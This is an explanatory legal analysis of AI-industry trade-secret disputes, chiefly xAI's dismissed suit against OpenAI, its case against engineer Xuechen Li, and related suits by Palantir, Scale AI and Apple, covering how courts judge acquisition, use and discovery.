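Fraiture did start work at OpenAI, but he said he had deleted the files before starting, and xAI had no facts suggesting that he used them afterwards. xAI was in effect asking Lin to infer use from copying. Before the February hearing, she wrote that doing so would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession", Law360 reported.

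The plaintiff in *Alert Enterprise*, a case cited in OpenAI's brief, alleged considerably more. It said its former employee had erased the evidence of his downloads and returned none of the files before he started at a competitor. The competitor denied that the files had reached its systems, but would not confirm that it had investigated or screened him. The court still dismissed the claim against the competitor, because nothing suggested that he took, used or disclosed the secrets after joining it.

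The finance executive had no experience with AI data centers before he joined xAI, and xAI argued that this suggested he used its secrets at OpenAI. Lin held that neither his inexperience nor his hostility when xAI contacted him supported that inference. xAI's argument is too broad because it would apply to anyone who learns a trade in one job and practises it in the next. Belanger suggests that xAI might have helped its case by showing that OpenAI's data center strategy suddenly began to resemble xAI's.

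The lesser allegations also failed to show that OpenAI had acquired or used a secret. The attempt to open an xAI document failed, so OpenAI got nothing from it, and xAI did not allege that the two people who had kept work chats gave OpenAI any information from them.

According to Courthouse News Service, Lin also worried about the effect on hiring. If companies were liable for what recruits did before they arrived, even if nobody used the material afterwards, they would risk a lawsuit whenever they hired someone who had improperly taken files from an old job. This argument is persuasive when the employer doesn't know about the files, but less so when it finds out and lets the new hire keep them.

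### An invented example

Suppose Maya, an engineer at firm A, writes the code that cleans the training data for its models. The code is a trade secret, and she has signed a confidentiality agreement. Firm B, a competitor, is recruiting her. Each fact below adds to the earlier ones unless the example says otherwise.

1. Maya copies the code to a private drive a week before she resigns. By breaking her duty of secrecy she has acquired it through improper means, so firm A can sue her. No element is met against firm B. xAI's allegations about Fraiture got about this far.

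2. Firm B's interviewers ask what she has been working on. The question meets no element either. If Maya answers by explaining how the code works, she discloses a secret and firm B receives it. If the interviewers recognise it as firm A's secret, that supplies knowledge. On the reported reading of Lin's June ruling, firm B still has not acquired anything. xAI wanted Lin to infer roughly this much about Li.

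3. A manager at firm B asks Maya to bring the files. Now there is inducement, which is one of the statute's improper means, and good evidence of knowledge as well. But acquisition is still missing until she hands something over.

4. The code is on firm B's server. If Maya put it there because the manager asked for it, firm B has actively acquired a secret that it had reason to know was stolen. That is misappropriation, even if nobody has run the code. Without the request, the answer depends on who knows. If Maya saved the file in her own work folder and nobody else is aware of it, firm B probably has only possession. If her team leader recognises it and adds it to the project's files, firm A can point to *San Jose Construction*, and a court might well let the claim proceed.

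5. Firm B builds a product from the code. This is use. If Maya did the work as part of her job, firm B can be vicariously liable even if her managers never knew where the code came from. Lin let Flexport's claim against Freightmate go forward on that kind of theory. To hold firm B liable for its own conduct, firm A must show that it knew, or had reason to know, about the theft when it used the code. A detailed letter from firm A would help to establish that for any use after the letter arrives. Firm B's customers, who only run the finished product, are in much the same position as Intel was in *Silvaco*.

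## Showing that stolen code shaped an AI model

To show that OpenAI had used the copied files, xAI would have needed evidence that they influenced something OpenAI built, but outsiders cannot see much of what OpenAI builds. Lin never reached this problem. Tishler introduced it at Beck Reed Riden with the contrasting example of a salesman who takes a customer list to a competitor. His old employer will probably hear about it, because its customers start getting calls.

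### From code to model

Engineers at an AI company write programs that collect and clean text, split it into tokens (word fragments) and run the training. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which make up most of the finished model. Users of a closed product like ChatGPT see only the model's answers, not the programs or the weights. An outsider who suspects theft has to infer the code from the answers, but many different programs could have led to similar answers.

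Technical tests for whether one model derives from another would not help much. Such tests can compare two models' weights, because a model made by further training another usually stays numerically close to the original. But xAI's main accusation was that engineers took source code. If two companies run the same training code on different data, from different random starting values, the resulting weights look unrelated. The test could show no link even if one company had stolen the other's entire method.

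Tishler argues that access alone would not solve the problem, because AI companies do not fully understand their own models. She quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in May 2024 that the company "certainly" had not solved interpretability, the problem of explaining why a model produces a given output. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that our understanding of models' internal mechanisms "is poor".

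Running xAI's code to train a model would legally count as use even if nobody could say which of the model's abilities came from it. OpenAI's internal records would presumably show what code it ran and who added it, and an expert can read those records without understanding the weights. The gap in understanding that Altman and Amodei describe would matter more at the end of a case, when a jury had to decide how much the theft was worth.

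Some secrets might not appear in the records either. In *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California counted relying on a secret to learn "what pitfalls to avoid" as using it. An engineer who remembers that one way of scoring answers ruined a training run could save his new employer weeks of expensive computing without copying a line of code.

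### Development that was too fast

Courts accept indirect evidence that stolen code was used because direct evidence is rare. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), much of the evidence was how quickly the accused company had progressed. WeRide, a self-driving car start-up, accused its former head of hardware, Kun Huang, of taking its code to a competitor, AllRide. Huang had copied files to a USB drive and wiped his company laptop before he left. Ten weeks after his last day, AllRide showed a video of a car that drove with nobody behind the wheel, stopped for pedestrians and changed lanes to pass slower vehicles.

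WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed this independently in ten weeks, even with a full research staff. AllRide replied that it might have had about 19 weeks but gave the court no evidence of when it had started.

The expert also noticed that AllRide had mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most designs put it on the front bumper or the rear-view mirror. The expert saw no inherent benefit in the roof position, but WeRide's code for interpreting the car's surroundings would be useful only with the radar there. The judge granted a preliminary injunction.

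Later evidence makes the speed argument look less secure. WeRide's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reported in *Preliminary Injunction Victory for Autonomous Vehicle and Artificial Intelligence Practice* (2019) that the source code it obtained from AllRide did not match the abilities described in AllRide's marketing. AllRide might have been hiding its real code, or the marketing might have exaggerated what the car could do. If the marketing was exaggerated, AllRide's development was not suspiciously fast.

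The question never went to trial. In April 2020 Judge Edward Davila granted WeRide a default, a win without trial, because the defendants had destroyed emails and corrupted source code. Winston & Strawn's *Evidence Spoliation by Autonomous Car Startup Results in Sanctions* (2020) describes the ruling. The firm later represented xAI against OpenAI.

Rapid development is most convincing as evidence of copying when the defendant started with nothing. Tishler's other examples are a company with no experience in an industry that suddenly released a competing product, and a manufacturer that had never been able to make a compact hose until it received someone else's designs. OpenAI, however, had been training language models for years before xAI existed. If ChatGPT had become better at reasoning a few months after Fraiture arrived, the most likely explanation would have been OpenAI's own research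 or methods that other labs had already published. The argument might work better against a small start-up that matched a leading lab despite lacking the computing power to run the necessary experiments.

Rapid improvement can still help a case against an established company. Valeo, a French car-parts maker, accused Nvidia of using parking-assistance code that a former Valeo engineer, Mohammad Moniruzzaman, had taken with him to Nvidia. Valeo pointed out that Nvidia's parking software had gone from "disaster" failures in March 2023 to much better results by June. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of Valeo's claims go to a jury, partly because of that improvement.

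But Valeo had much more evidence than speed. Nvidia did not dispute that Moniruzzaman had the files while he wrote software for Nvidia, and German police had found confidential Valeo documents pinned to the walls of his workspace. Valeo had also been through discovery. The court still rejected its claims over two secrets, for which Valeo had little evidence beyond its expert's reading of emails and the kind of work another former Valeo engineer did at Nvidia.

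### Copied mistakes

Two companies can easily write programs that do the same job, but they are unlikely to make the same strange mistake. Shared mistakes were the main evidence in *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co., Ltd.*, a 2015 order, also by Davila, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Autodesk makes AutoCAD, a program for technical drawing. ZWSoft, a Chinese competitor, had built its products on licensed code until 2012, when it announced a program that it said it had written itself.

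According to Autodesk, the new program had AutoCAD's old bugs. When a user tried to colour in a drawing of a clover and flower petals, both programs could colour the petals but leave the clover blank. Both also failed to trim certain lines where two overlapping shapes had similar radiuses. ZWSoft had advertised its products as offering a working environment "almost identical to AutoCAD".

ZWSoft objected that Autodesk had not explained how ZWSoft got the code. Davila let the claim proceed because, before discovery, only ZWSoft could know exactly what it had done. Autodesk (2015) announced a settlement that November, so Davila never decided whether ZWSoft had copied anything.

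Shared mistakes seem, in principle, to be the most promising evidence that stolen code shaped a language model. xAI claimed its method of splitting text into tokens as one of its secrets. Many AI companies charge by the token, so a customer can learn something about how a model splits text by sending it odd strings and checking the bill. If a rival's model began splitting rare strings in the same peculiar way as Grok, an expert could argue that this was evidence of copying.

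Even then, the rival would have innocent explanations. Companies build on the same open-source software, bugs included, and train on overlapping data. The web is also full of text that chatbots wrote, so a model can reproduce another model's quirks without anyone stealing code. Most bugs in training code would also be harder to recognise than AutoCAD's, which showed up as a blank clover on the screen. A mistake in a training program might only make a model slightly worse at long multiplication, which many models already do badly.

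xAI's data center secrets might actually have been easier to trace than its code, because a plaintiff can compare buildings, equipment orders and construction times. Those comparisons would still need some feature that was unusual to xAI, since every large data center needs power and cooling.

### Patent filings

A company that patents a stolen method has to describe it publicly. In *3D Systems v. Wynne* (2022), a manufacturer of 3D printers sued former employees who had founded a competitor, Intrepid Automation. According to Tishler at Beck Reed Riden, the court relied partly on Intrepid's patent filings in deciding whether the claims could proceed. Tishler recommends that plaintiffs look for patent applications on technology close to their own secrets.

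3D Systems later lost. In Wilson Elser's *Monks, McCloskey, Potiker Score Massive Win for 3D Printing Client*, the defence lawyers say the judge threw out all the trade-secret claims before trial because 3D Systems had never properly defined its 12 alleged secrets. A jury then found that 3D Systems had itself misappropriated Intrepid's secrets and awarded $5.6 million in compensation and $6 million in punitive damages, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell, Intrepid's lawyers. The patent filings had helped start an investigation but did little more.

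Evidence that persuades a jury can also fail to convince a judge. *Federal Circuit Upholds Decision to Overturn $64,000,000 Jury Verdict* (Staren and Racioppo, 2025) describes a suit in which Coda Development accused Goodyear of taking its trade secrets and naming the wrong inventors on a patent. A jury awarded Coda $64 million, but the trial judge overturned the trade-secret verdict and an appeals court agreed.

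Patents would have been almost useless to xAI because the US patent office normally publishes an application about 18 months after filing. If OpenAI had applied to patent something it learned from xAI's engineers in August 2025, the application would probably have become public in early 2027, well after Lin closed the case. AI companies also have a reason not to patent their training methods, since competitors could read the patents. Research papers appear faster, but labs working on the same problem often arrive at similar ideas independently.

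### Needing evidence to get evidence

The best proof of use is in the defendant's code and internal messages, which a plaintiff normally cannot demand until its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. In January 2026, Judge Lin said she was inclined to pause discovery until she had heard OpenAI's motion to dismiss, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026).

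She also planned to set a deadline after which xAI could not claim any more secrets, a method she had seen judges use in patent cases. Such deadlines are meant to stop a plaintiff from studying a competitor's code before identifying its own secrets, and then claiming whatever looks familiar.

AI makes this worse. Tishler cites two scholars who both found that AI companies tend to claim too much as secret: Camilla Hrdy, in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* (2025), and John Villasenor, in *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrecy, and the Challenge of Transparency* (2024). Villasenor also warned that some courts want a complaint to identify the secrets precisely, which is difficult for a company that cannot explain how its system works. He wrote that it is not enough for a plaintiff to say of its algorithm that "whatever it is doing, it is our trade secret".

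Federal plaintiffs in California have since had some relief on that point. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court, held that whether a company has identified its secrets well enough under the DTSA is usually a question for later in the case, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Appellate Courts Continue to Require That Trade Secrets Be Defined*. The ruling did not help xAI, because Lin objected to xAI's allegations about OpenAI.

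Besides pointing to its need for discovery, xAI asked Lin at the February hearing to consider the "whole gestalt" of the allegations about individual employees (Atkins, *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit*, 2026). The Daily Journal's *Judge signals skepticism toward xAI trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026) describes this argument as a "loose pattern". In the February order, Lin rejected the argument even on a reading favourable to xAI.

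In *Autodesk*, Davila refused to demand facts that only the defendant had, which looks helpful to xAI. But Autodesk already had evidence from ZWSoft's product and was missing only an account of how the code got there. xAI could describe in detail how code left its own systems, but it had no evidence from OpenAI's.

Some courts are less strict. Smith Anderson's *2023 Year End Review* covers a dispute in which Ahern, an equipment-rental company, accused its competitor EquipmentShare of recruiting Ahern employees to steal secrets. A federal appeals court ruled that a plaintiff can sometimes allege misappropriation "on information and belief", the phrase xAI used in its first complaint. That court covers a different part of the country, so its ruling did not bind Lin.

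Plaintiffs who get past this obstacle have often been lucky. Fortune (2023) reported that Valeo learned about Moniruzzaman when he shared his screen during a video call with former colleagues, who recognised their own source code. Nvidia settled the case in December 2025, a month before trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025). A former ZWSoft employee tipped off Autodesk, although ZWSoft told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that he was angry about a bonus. An engineer who rewrites a stolen training method and never shows it to his old team is much harder to catch.

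### The request for six more months

After the February ruling, xAI requested a six-month pause, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees, Bloomberg Law reported. Lin refused the request because she thought xAI should have investigated before it sued.

xAI later asked for permission to file yet another complaint in six months, hoping that its separate suit against Li would turn up evidence against OpenAI. Lin refused that too when she dismissed the case in June, and for the same reason, according to heise online.

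xAI had not been forced to sue so early. The DTSA gives a company three years from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it. xAI could have pursued Li first and added or sued OpenAI later if his files or testimony pointed there.

Waiting is also risky because a competitor could keep using the secrets and evidence could disappear, as it did in *WeRide*. Tishler recommends that plaintiffs demand early that the other side preserve its engineering records. A company can make this demand by letter before it sues, but a dishonest competitor could ignore it.

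### What a looser rule would open up

If copying by a departing engineer were enough to get discovery from his next employer, any AI company that lost staff could ask to inspect a rival's code. The leading labs hire from one another constantly, so each would soon have grounds to inspect several others. Discovery can also be broad. The court in *WeRide* eventually ordered the defendants to hand over all their source code repositories for copying and analysis, but only after finding serious misconduct.

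Confidentiality orders reduce this danger. Judges can restrict source code to outside lawyers and experts, so xAI's engineers would not see OpenAI's training code. The search would still be expensive and disruptive, and a company might sue mainly to impose that burden on a rival.

A narrower inspection could avoid some of these problems. A judge can order limited discovery early, as one has since done for Apple in its case against OpenAI. A neutral expert could also compare the two companies' code and report only whether they match. ZWSoft asked for such an expert in California. Valeo, which had also sued Nvidia in Germany, withdrew one of its cases there after a court-appointed expert reported, although the court in its American suit later set a trial date.

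In the xAI case, the expert could have checked whether any of the files that Li and Fraiture copied had reached OpenAI's repositories. This would have been much less intrusive than a general search. But comparing files would probably miss a method that an engineer had rewritten from memory.

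## Suing the engineer who left

xAI had an easier target in Li himself. Copying the files was his own act, and xAI's security software had logged it, so xAI did not have to work out what was happening inside another company. Because improper acquisition is enough by itself, xAI could also win without showing that Li had used the code or passed it on. Lin noticed the difference when she dismissed the OpenAI case in February. xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees", she wrote in a passage that heise online's *No plausible claim* quotes, but OpenAI was the only defendant in front of her.

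xAI filed *xAI v. Li* in the same court on 28 August 2025.

### The agreements Li had signed

A company that sues a former employee can usually also claim breach of contract. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li signed a confidentiality agreement when he started in February 2024. It covers trade secrets and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, so xAI could win on the contract even if some of the files did not meet the statutory test for a trade secret. The agreement also required Li to return company material when he left, delete any copies on his own systems and let xAI check that he had done so.

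On his last day, 1 August, Li signed a termination certificate stating that he had complied. xAI says he was lying and sued him for fraud as well.

xAI's remaining claims were under the DTSA and a California statute against taking computer data without permission. The law firm DDG describes this mix of statutory and contract claims as a common strategy in American technology disputes. California's trade secrets act leaves contract claims alone, so Li could not use OpenAI's argument that the act displaces other state claims to get rid of them.

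### What xAI says happened

Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and worked on all parts of its technology. In the summer of 2025, xAI arranged the sale of about $7 million of his shares. He received the second payment on 25 July. xAI says that on that day he copied files from his work laptop to personal storage, after renaming and compressing them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later.

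xAI found the upload on 11 August, during a routine review of its security logs, and wrote to Li that day demanding the files. By its account, he responded by changing the password to the account that held them. He then met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August, with a criminal defence lawyer beside him, and gave them a handwritten statement admitting that he had taken the files and tried to cover his tracks. On 18 August he agreed to a forensic search of his devices and accounts. xAI says he left out the new password, which he claimed not to remember a week after setting it, and several accounts that he had not mentioned.

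The complaint vaguely describes what he took as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's. The accusation that he took the "entire code base" appears in Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), which covers the first hearing.

Li denies wrongdoing, but the arguments reported from his court filings are about what xAI can force him to hand over, and include no other explanation for the upload. The handwritten statement is his biggest problem if xAI has described it accurately. His lawyers may try to keep it from a jury, because xAI itself describes the August meetings as negotiations, and federal evidence rules often exclude what people say while trying to settle a dispute.

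### The restraining order

On 2 September, Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) told Li to:

- give up his existing devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files
- list every place where he had kept xAI's confidential information
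- supply his passwords and help xAI recover any he had forgotten
- answer written questions under oath within seven days, and sit for a deposition (sworn questioning by xAI's lawyers) within ten

He could buy new devices, as long as he moved nothing onto them from the old ones.

Lin also barred him from any role involving generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor of xAI, and from discussing the subject with those companies' staff, suppliers or customers. Read literally, the second ban covered talking about generative AI with anyone who paid for ChatGPT. Both bans would last until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information, but the order would expire on 7 October unless Lin or the parties extended it.

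For an AI researcher, the ban was close to a temporary noncompete. Lin had the evidence of a threat that the DTSA requires for such conditions, because xAI accused Li of keeping files, not just of knowing information. Letting xAI decide when the ban ended is harder to justify.

The order is also a weaker victory for xAI than it looks. Tishler wrote at Beck Reed Riden that it confirmed xAI was likely to win its trade-secret claim against Li, but Bloomberg Law reported that Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that Lin would issue some kind of order. An engineer who contested an order from the start might get narrower terms.

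### The FBI and the right to silence

The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li's home, his car, his hotel room and Li himself. They took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive, according to his filings, which Tishler summarised at Beck Reed Riden. The government told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation.

Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years for each count. Prosecutors have to prove more than xAI does, because they must show that Li knew the information was proprietary, intended to benefit someone other than its owner, and knew the owner would be harmed. Tishler's examples of sentences range from two years for a man who conspired to send an electric vehicle company's secrets to 14 years for a chemist also convicted of economic espionage.

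The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. This can also cover handing over a laptop, because a person who produces a device admits that it exists and that he has it. Li's lawyers argued that xAI's demands would give the police a "link in the chain". They objected especially to making him identify his devices, his accounts and anyone who might have received xAI's data.

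Lin had anticipated the problem and given Li one day to say which parts of her order he would refuse to obey on this ground, though she thought the bans on using the files and working on generative AI did not raise the problem. On 9 September she ruled that he had to attend the deposition and respond to xAI's requests, but could claim the privilege in response to individual questions. She also let xAI start demanding evidence from third parties "without further delay".

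Staying silent is riskier for the engineer in a civil case than in a criminal one, because a civil jury may be allowed to hold his silence against him. It could also have kept him out of work until xAI confirmed that its files were gone. xAI would do that only after searching his accounts, and helping with the search might have incriminated him.

Lin later scheduled a hearing for 2 December 2025 on whether to replace the temporary order with a preliminary injunction. The civil suit was evidently still open in 2026, because xAI still hoped it would turn up evidence against OpenAI. There are no public reports of a final judgment in that suit or of criminal charges against Li. He could still be charged, since prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges and rarely announce that they have dropped an investigation.

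Tishler predicted in 2025 that a conviction would dramatically strengthen xAI's case against OpenAI by shifting the argument from whether there was a theft to what OpenAI knew about it. This now looks too optimistic. Lin accepted in February that employees had taken confidential information and dismissed the case anyway, so proof of the theft would not have supplied what the case against OpenAI lacked. Testimony from Li about his dealings with OpenAI might have supplied it, but the threat of prosecution gave him a reason to keep quiet.

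### Did the order hurt xAI's other case?

OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer, and Tishler sees a trade-off for xAI. xAI protected its code by keeping Li out of OpenAI, but because he never worked there, xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used what he took or was vicariously liable for anything he did as an employee. Tishler advises companies to consider this trade-off when deciding what to ask a court for first.

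The restraining order may not be why Li never joined OpenAI. xAI gave his start date as 19 August, but he had still not started when Lin issued the order two weeks later. OpenAI admitted in its answer that it revoked the offer but did not say when. Tishler has said both that OpenAI withdrew it shortly after Li accepted, which he had done by 1 August, and that it did so after the restraining order. On the other hand, Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* still called OpenAI his new employer when Lin issued the order.

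The trade-off also matters less than it appears. No court order stopped Fraiture from starting at OpenAI, and xAI still had no facts to show that he used its code there. If Li had started there too, xAI probably could not have seen his work either. And a sensible company would not leave its source code with a rival's new hire just to strengthen a lawsuit.

Suing OpenAI so quickly probably hurt xAI more. It filed that suit 15 days after Lin allowed it to seek evidence from third parties in the Li case. xAI could have used that permission to subpoena OpenAI for the recruiter's messages with Li. OpenAI could have fought the subpoena, but not by invoking the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, which companies don't have.

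### Palantir's former employees in New York

Employers outside California can often enforce promises that California would void. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, sued to enforce several such promises in a federal court in New York after its former employee Hirsh Jain founded Percepta, a rival AI company. Two engineers, Radha Jain and Joanna Cohen, followed him there. Palantir said Percepta had recruited at least ten of its former employees within months, who made up nearly half of the start-up's staff, according to Neal & Leroy's *Non-compete Enforceability in the AI Sector* (2026).

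All three had agreed not to do their Palantir jobs at any "same or similar business" for a year, and not to solicit Palantir's customers or employees for two. In February 2026 the court granted Palantir part of the preliminary injunction it wanted:

| Promise | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Not to recruit Palantir's employees | Enforced against Hirsh Jain and Radha Jain |
| To keep information confidential | Enforced against Cohen |
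| Not to solicit customers | Not enforced |
| Not to work for a competitor | Not enforced against Radha Jain or Cohen |

Seward & Kissel's *Employment Litigation Roundup* (2026) reports that the noncompete was "likely unenforceable" because it was too broad. Palantir works in almost every industry, so a ban on joining a similar business would have ruled out nearly any company in AI or data analytics. The customer clause also failed because it covered anyone who had used or even asked about Palantir's services in the previous two years, including customers the three had never dealt with.

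Palantir had better evidence for the promises the court enforced. Text messages showed attempts to recruit its staff, and Cohen had sent herself internal documents around the time she resigned. Nothing suggested that Percepta had received them, but the court thought the risk of misuse was enough to justify an order against her. That reasoning would not have helped xAI, which was trying to hold OpenAI liable for something already done.

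California and New York differ less than their reputations suggest. xAI had already won an order protecting its confidential information in California, and Lin temporarily restricted Li's work more than the New York court restricted Cohen's. Palantir's advantage in New York was the ban on recruiting former colleagues, a kind of promise that some California courts have refused to enforce. A better-drafted noncompete might also have survived in New York. Neither promise would have stopped OpenAI's recruiter from contacting xAI's engineers, because OpenAI had not signed anything.

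In some states, however, an employee's contract can help a company sue the new employer too. Seward & Kissel also describe *Payscale v. Norman*, in which a sales executive left for a competitor despite an 18-month nationwide noncompete. Delaware's Supreme Court revived Payscale's claims against the executive and its claim that the new employer had interfered with the contract. Major customers had switched to the competitor soon after the executive arrived, and several other former Payscale employees already worked there. The court considered these facts enough, at this stage, to infer solicitation or misuse of confidential information. It expressed no view on whether the noncompete was enforceable.

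Delaware's test for a complaint is also easier to pass, since the claim only has to be "reasonably conceivable". Even under that test, xAI would have had trouble copying this approach, because OpenAI cannot unlawfully interfere with a noncompete that California does not allow.

### What xAI could recover from Li

A suit against one person can work quickly. In late 2025, Juries.ai, whose software simulates juries, sued its fired cofounder in the same federal district where xAI sued. Less than a month later, they agreed to a permanent order barring him from using the company's proprietary information, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Jury Simulator Cofounder Blocked From Using Trade Secrets* (2025).

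xAI could similarly get its files back from Li and a permanent ban on his using them. It could not make him forget how Grok was trained. Nor could the court order a search of OpenAI's code as a remedy against Li, since OpenAI is not a defendant in that case. The restraining order did apply to anyone "acting in concert with him", so a company that knowingly helped him exploit the files could have been in trouble. But xAI would first have had to find out that this was happening.

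The amount xAI could recover from Li is also limited. xAI said the stolen material could save a competitor "billions in R&D dollars", but Li received $7 million for his shares, which is less than one percent of even $1 billion. If nobody ever used the code, xAI would have difficulty proving even a $7 million loss. If a competitor did use it, most of the profit would belong to that competitor, and xAI could not collect it through a judgment against Li.

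## Apple v. OpenAI and Scale AI v. Mercor

Two other suits in Lin's federal district name the hiring company as a defendant. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor, a competitor in supplying AI companies with training data. On 10 July 2026, less than four weeks after xAI's final defeat, Apple sued OpenAI over its hiring for a new hardware division. The facts in these suits are not very similar to those in xAI's case. Apple in particular has evidence of what OpenAI's interviewers asked for, which xAI never had.

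### Scale AI v. Mercor

Scale and Mercor both find people to write, check and grade the examples that AI models learn from. Scale accused a former employee, Eugene Ling, of moving more than 100 confidential documents to a personal drive before he joined Mercor. It also alleged that he was in contact with Mercor's chief executive before he moved them, and that he approached one of Scale's customers on Mercor's behalf.

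The contact with the chief executive does little to help Scale by itself, because people about to change jobs talk to their next employer, and at a start-up that often means the chief executive. Scale would need to know what the two men discussed. xAI had the same problem with OpenAI's recruiter, although a court would attribute a chief executive's knowledge to his company more readily than a recruiter's.

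The approach to the customer is better evidence, because a pitch that draws on Scale's confidential plans for that customer would be a use of them. A former employer can also discover this kind of use, since the customer may mention it. But a salesman can call a customer he knows without opening any stolen files, so Scale would still have to connect the pitch to the documents.

Mercor responded that Ling had told it about old documents in a personal drive, but that it had never opened them and had offered to have him destroy them. If that is right, Mercor knew about the files but did not acquire or use them, and Scale's claim against Mercor would depend heavily on the customer.

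In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction in a dispute between two AI data companies. The available description does not name the companies, and although it fits Scale and Mercor, it could also fit other firms in the business. Without a document connecting the order to Scale's suit, the order can't be counted as a win for Scale or its reasoning used to explain Scale's case. The current status of Scale's suit is unclear.

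### What Apple accuses OpenAI of

Apple's suit is about hardware, not AI models. In 2025 OpenAI bought io Products, a start-up designing consumer devices, for about $6.5 billion. One of io's founders, Tang Tan, had spent 24 years at Apple, where he was vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. He is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. According to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), Bloomberg has reported that OpenAI's first device will be a doughnut-shaped smart speaker priced above $300.

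In March 2026, iyO, a start-up that makes a computer worn in the ear, brought trade-secret claims over the same hardware plans. iyO had shown its product to people connected with io and OpenAI while seeking investment, so the dispute did not arise from ordinary hiring.

Apple sued Tan, io, OpenAI and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026. No court has yet decided whether the accusations in Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) are true. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI.

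Apple says Tan and his colleagues used job interviews to extract its secrets. They allegedly told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" for "show and tell", including batteries, circuit boards and back glass in different colours. OpenAI's instructions also mentioned prototypes and computer design files, and required slides for a "Technical Deep Dive" into the candidate's work. One candidate said he "didn't know we could take those from the office".

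Tan allegedly referred to an unannounced product by its internal code name, asking "What's the plan[?]" Another candidate began downloading files and taking screenshots of a secret project in the hours before his interview, and Tan then asked him about the project.

The code-name question is the more damaging allegation. Lin called the question about "past work" routine, and an engineer can answer it without revealing anything confidential. Answering the code-name question, however, means disclosing confidential plans for an unannounced Apple product. Tan would have known the answer was secret because he spent years as one of the executives responsible for such products. He is also a senior officer of OpenAI, so Apple can attribute the alleged conduct to the company more easily than xAI can.

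The parts candidates brought are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone can buy an iPhone and take out the battery, and the DTSA allows reverse engineering. Apple does not specify in its complaint which parts came from unreleased products. If candidates brought only components already on sale, the sessions may have revealed little beyond how well the candidates could explain their own work.

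Liu allegedly kept an Apple laptop when he left on 22 January. On 9 February he discovered that a software fault still let him into Apple's network storage, and told Alyssa Peng, a friend who still worked at Apple, in a message that began "LOL". Over the following weeks he allegedly downloaded dozens of files, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards and a compilation of technical files of more than a thousand pages.

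Peng allegedly kept him up to date on Apple's projects and suppliers. He in turn told her how to copy files without alerting the security team, and which confidential material to study for her own OpenAI interview. She joined OpenAI in April.

The timing matters for vicarious liability. Lin rejected that theory in xAI's case partly because the engineers had allegedly copied the code before they worked for OpenAI. Liu was already employed by OpenAI to design hardware when he allegedly took Apple's files. If he took them for that work, OpenAI could be liable even if his managers didn't know. Apple would still have to show that he took them as part of his job and not for himself or for Peng.

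Apple is asking the court only for a preliminary injunction against Liu, not damages, because his employment contract has an arbitration clause with an exception that lets Apple seek such an injunction in court.

Tan and his colleagues allegedly gave recruits an internal Apple document, marked "Need to Know", on what managers do when an employee leaves. They also allegedly told recruits not to name their next employer and to tell OpenAI if Apple asked them to sign anything. Some of this is unremarkable. A lawyer might well advise a departing employee not to sign new papers, and people have ordinary reasons to avoid being walked straight out of the building, as Apple does with some leavers. Sharing the internal document is harder to explain. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Apple may use the alleged evasion as evidence of improper means and as a sign that people understood the information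 to be confidential.

Apple's clearest allegation that OpenAI used its trade secrets concerns a supplier rather than interviews. Apple says one of its metal-finishing suppliers carried out one of Apple's secret multi-step techniques for OpenAI, after OpenAI or its partners misled the supplier into thinking Apple had agreed. Apple also accuses OpenAI of asking a second supplier questions about batteries and power components that only an insider would know to ask.

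If Apple is right about the metal finishing, it can prove use through people at the supplier, who would know what they did and who asked them to do it. Apple wouldn't need to take apart a product or read OpenAI's internal code. xAI had no comparable witness, because an AI company can run a rival's training method on its own computers without involving outsiders.

Most of the other evidence came from messages left on Apple-owned work devices, which showed the candidates' side of their dealings with OpenAI. Apple concedes that it has "virtually no visibility" into what happened inside OpenAI, so its complaint is much more specific about what OpenAI asked for than about what went into OpenAI's products.

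### OpenAI's denials

OpenAI said in July that it knew of no evidence that the complaint had merit, as reported in Business Today's *OpenAI rejects Apple's Trade Secret theft claims, says 'no evidence' supports lawsuit* (2026). On 3 August it published a longer reply, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), with emails and text messages attached.

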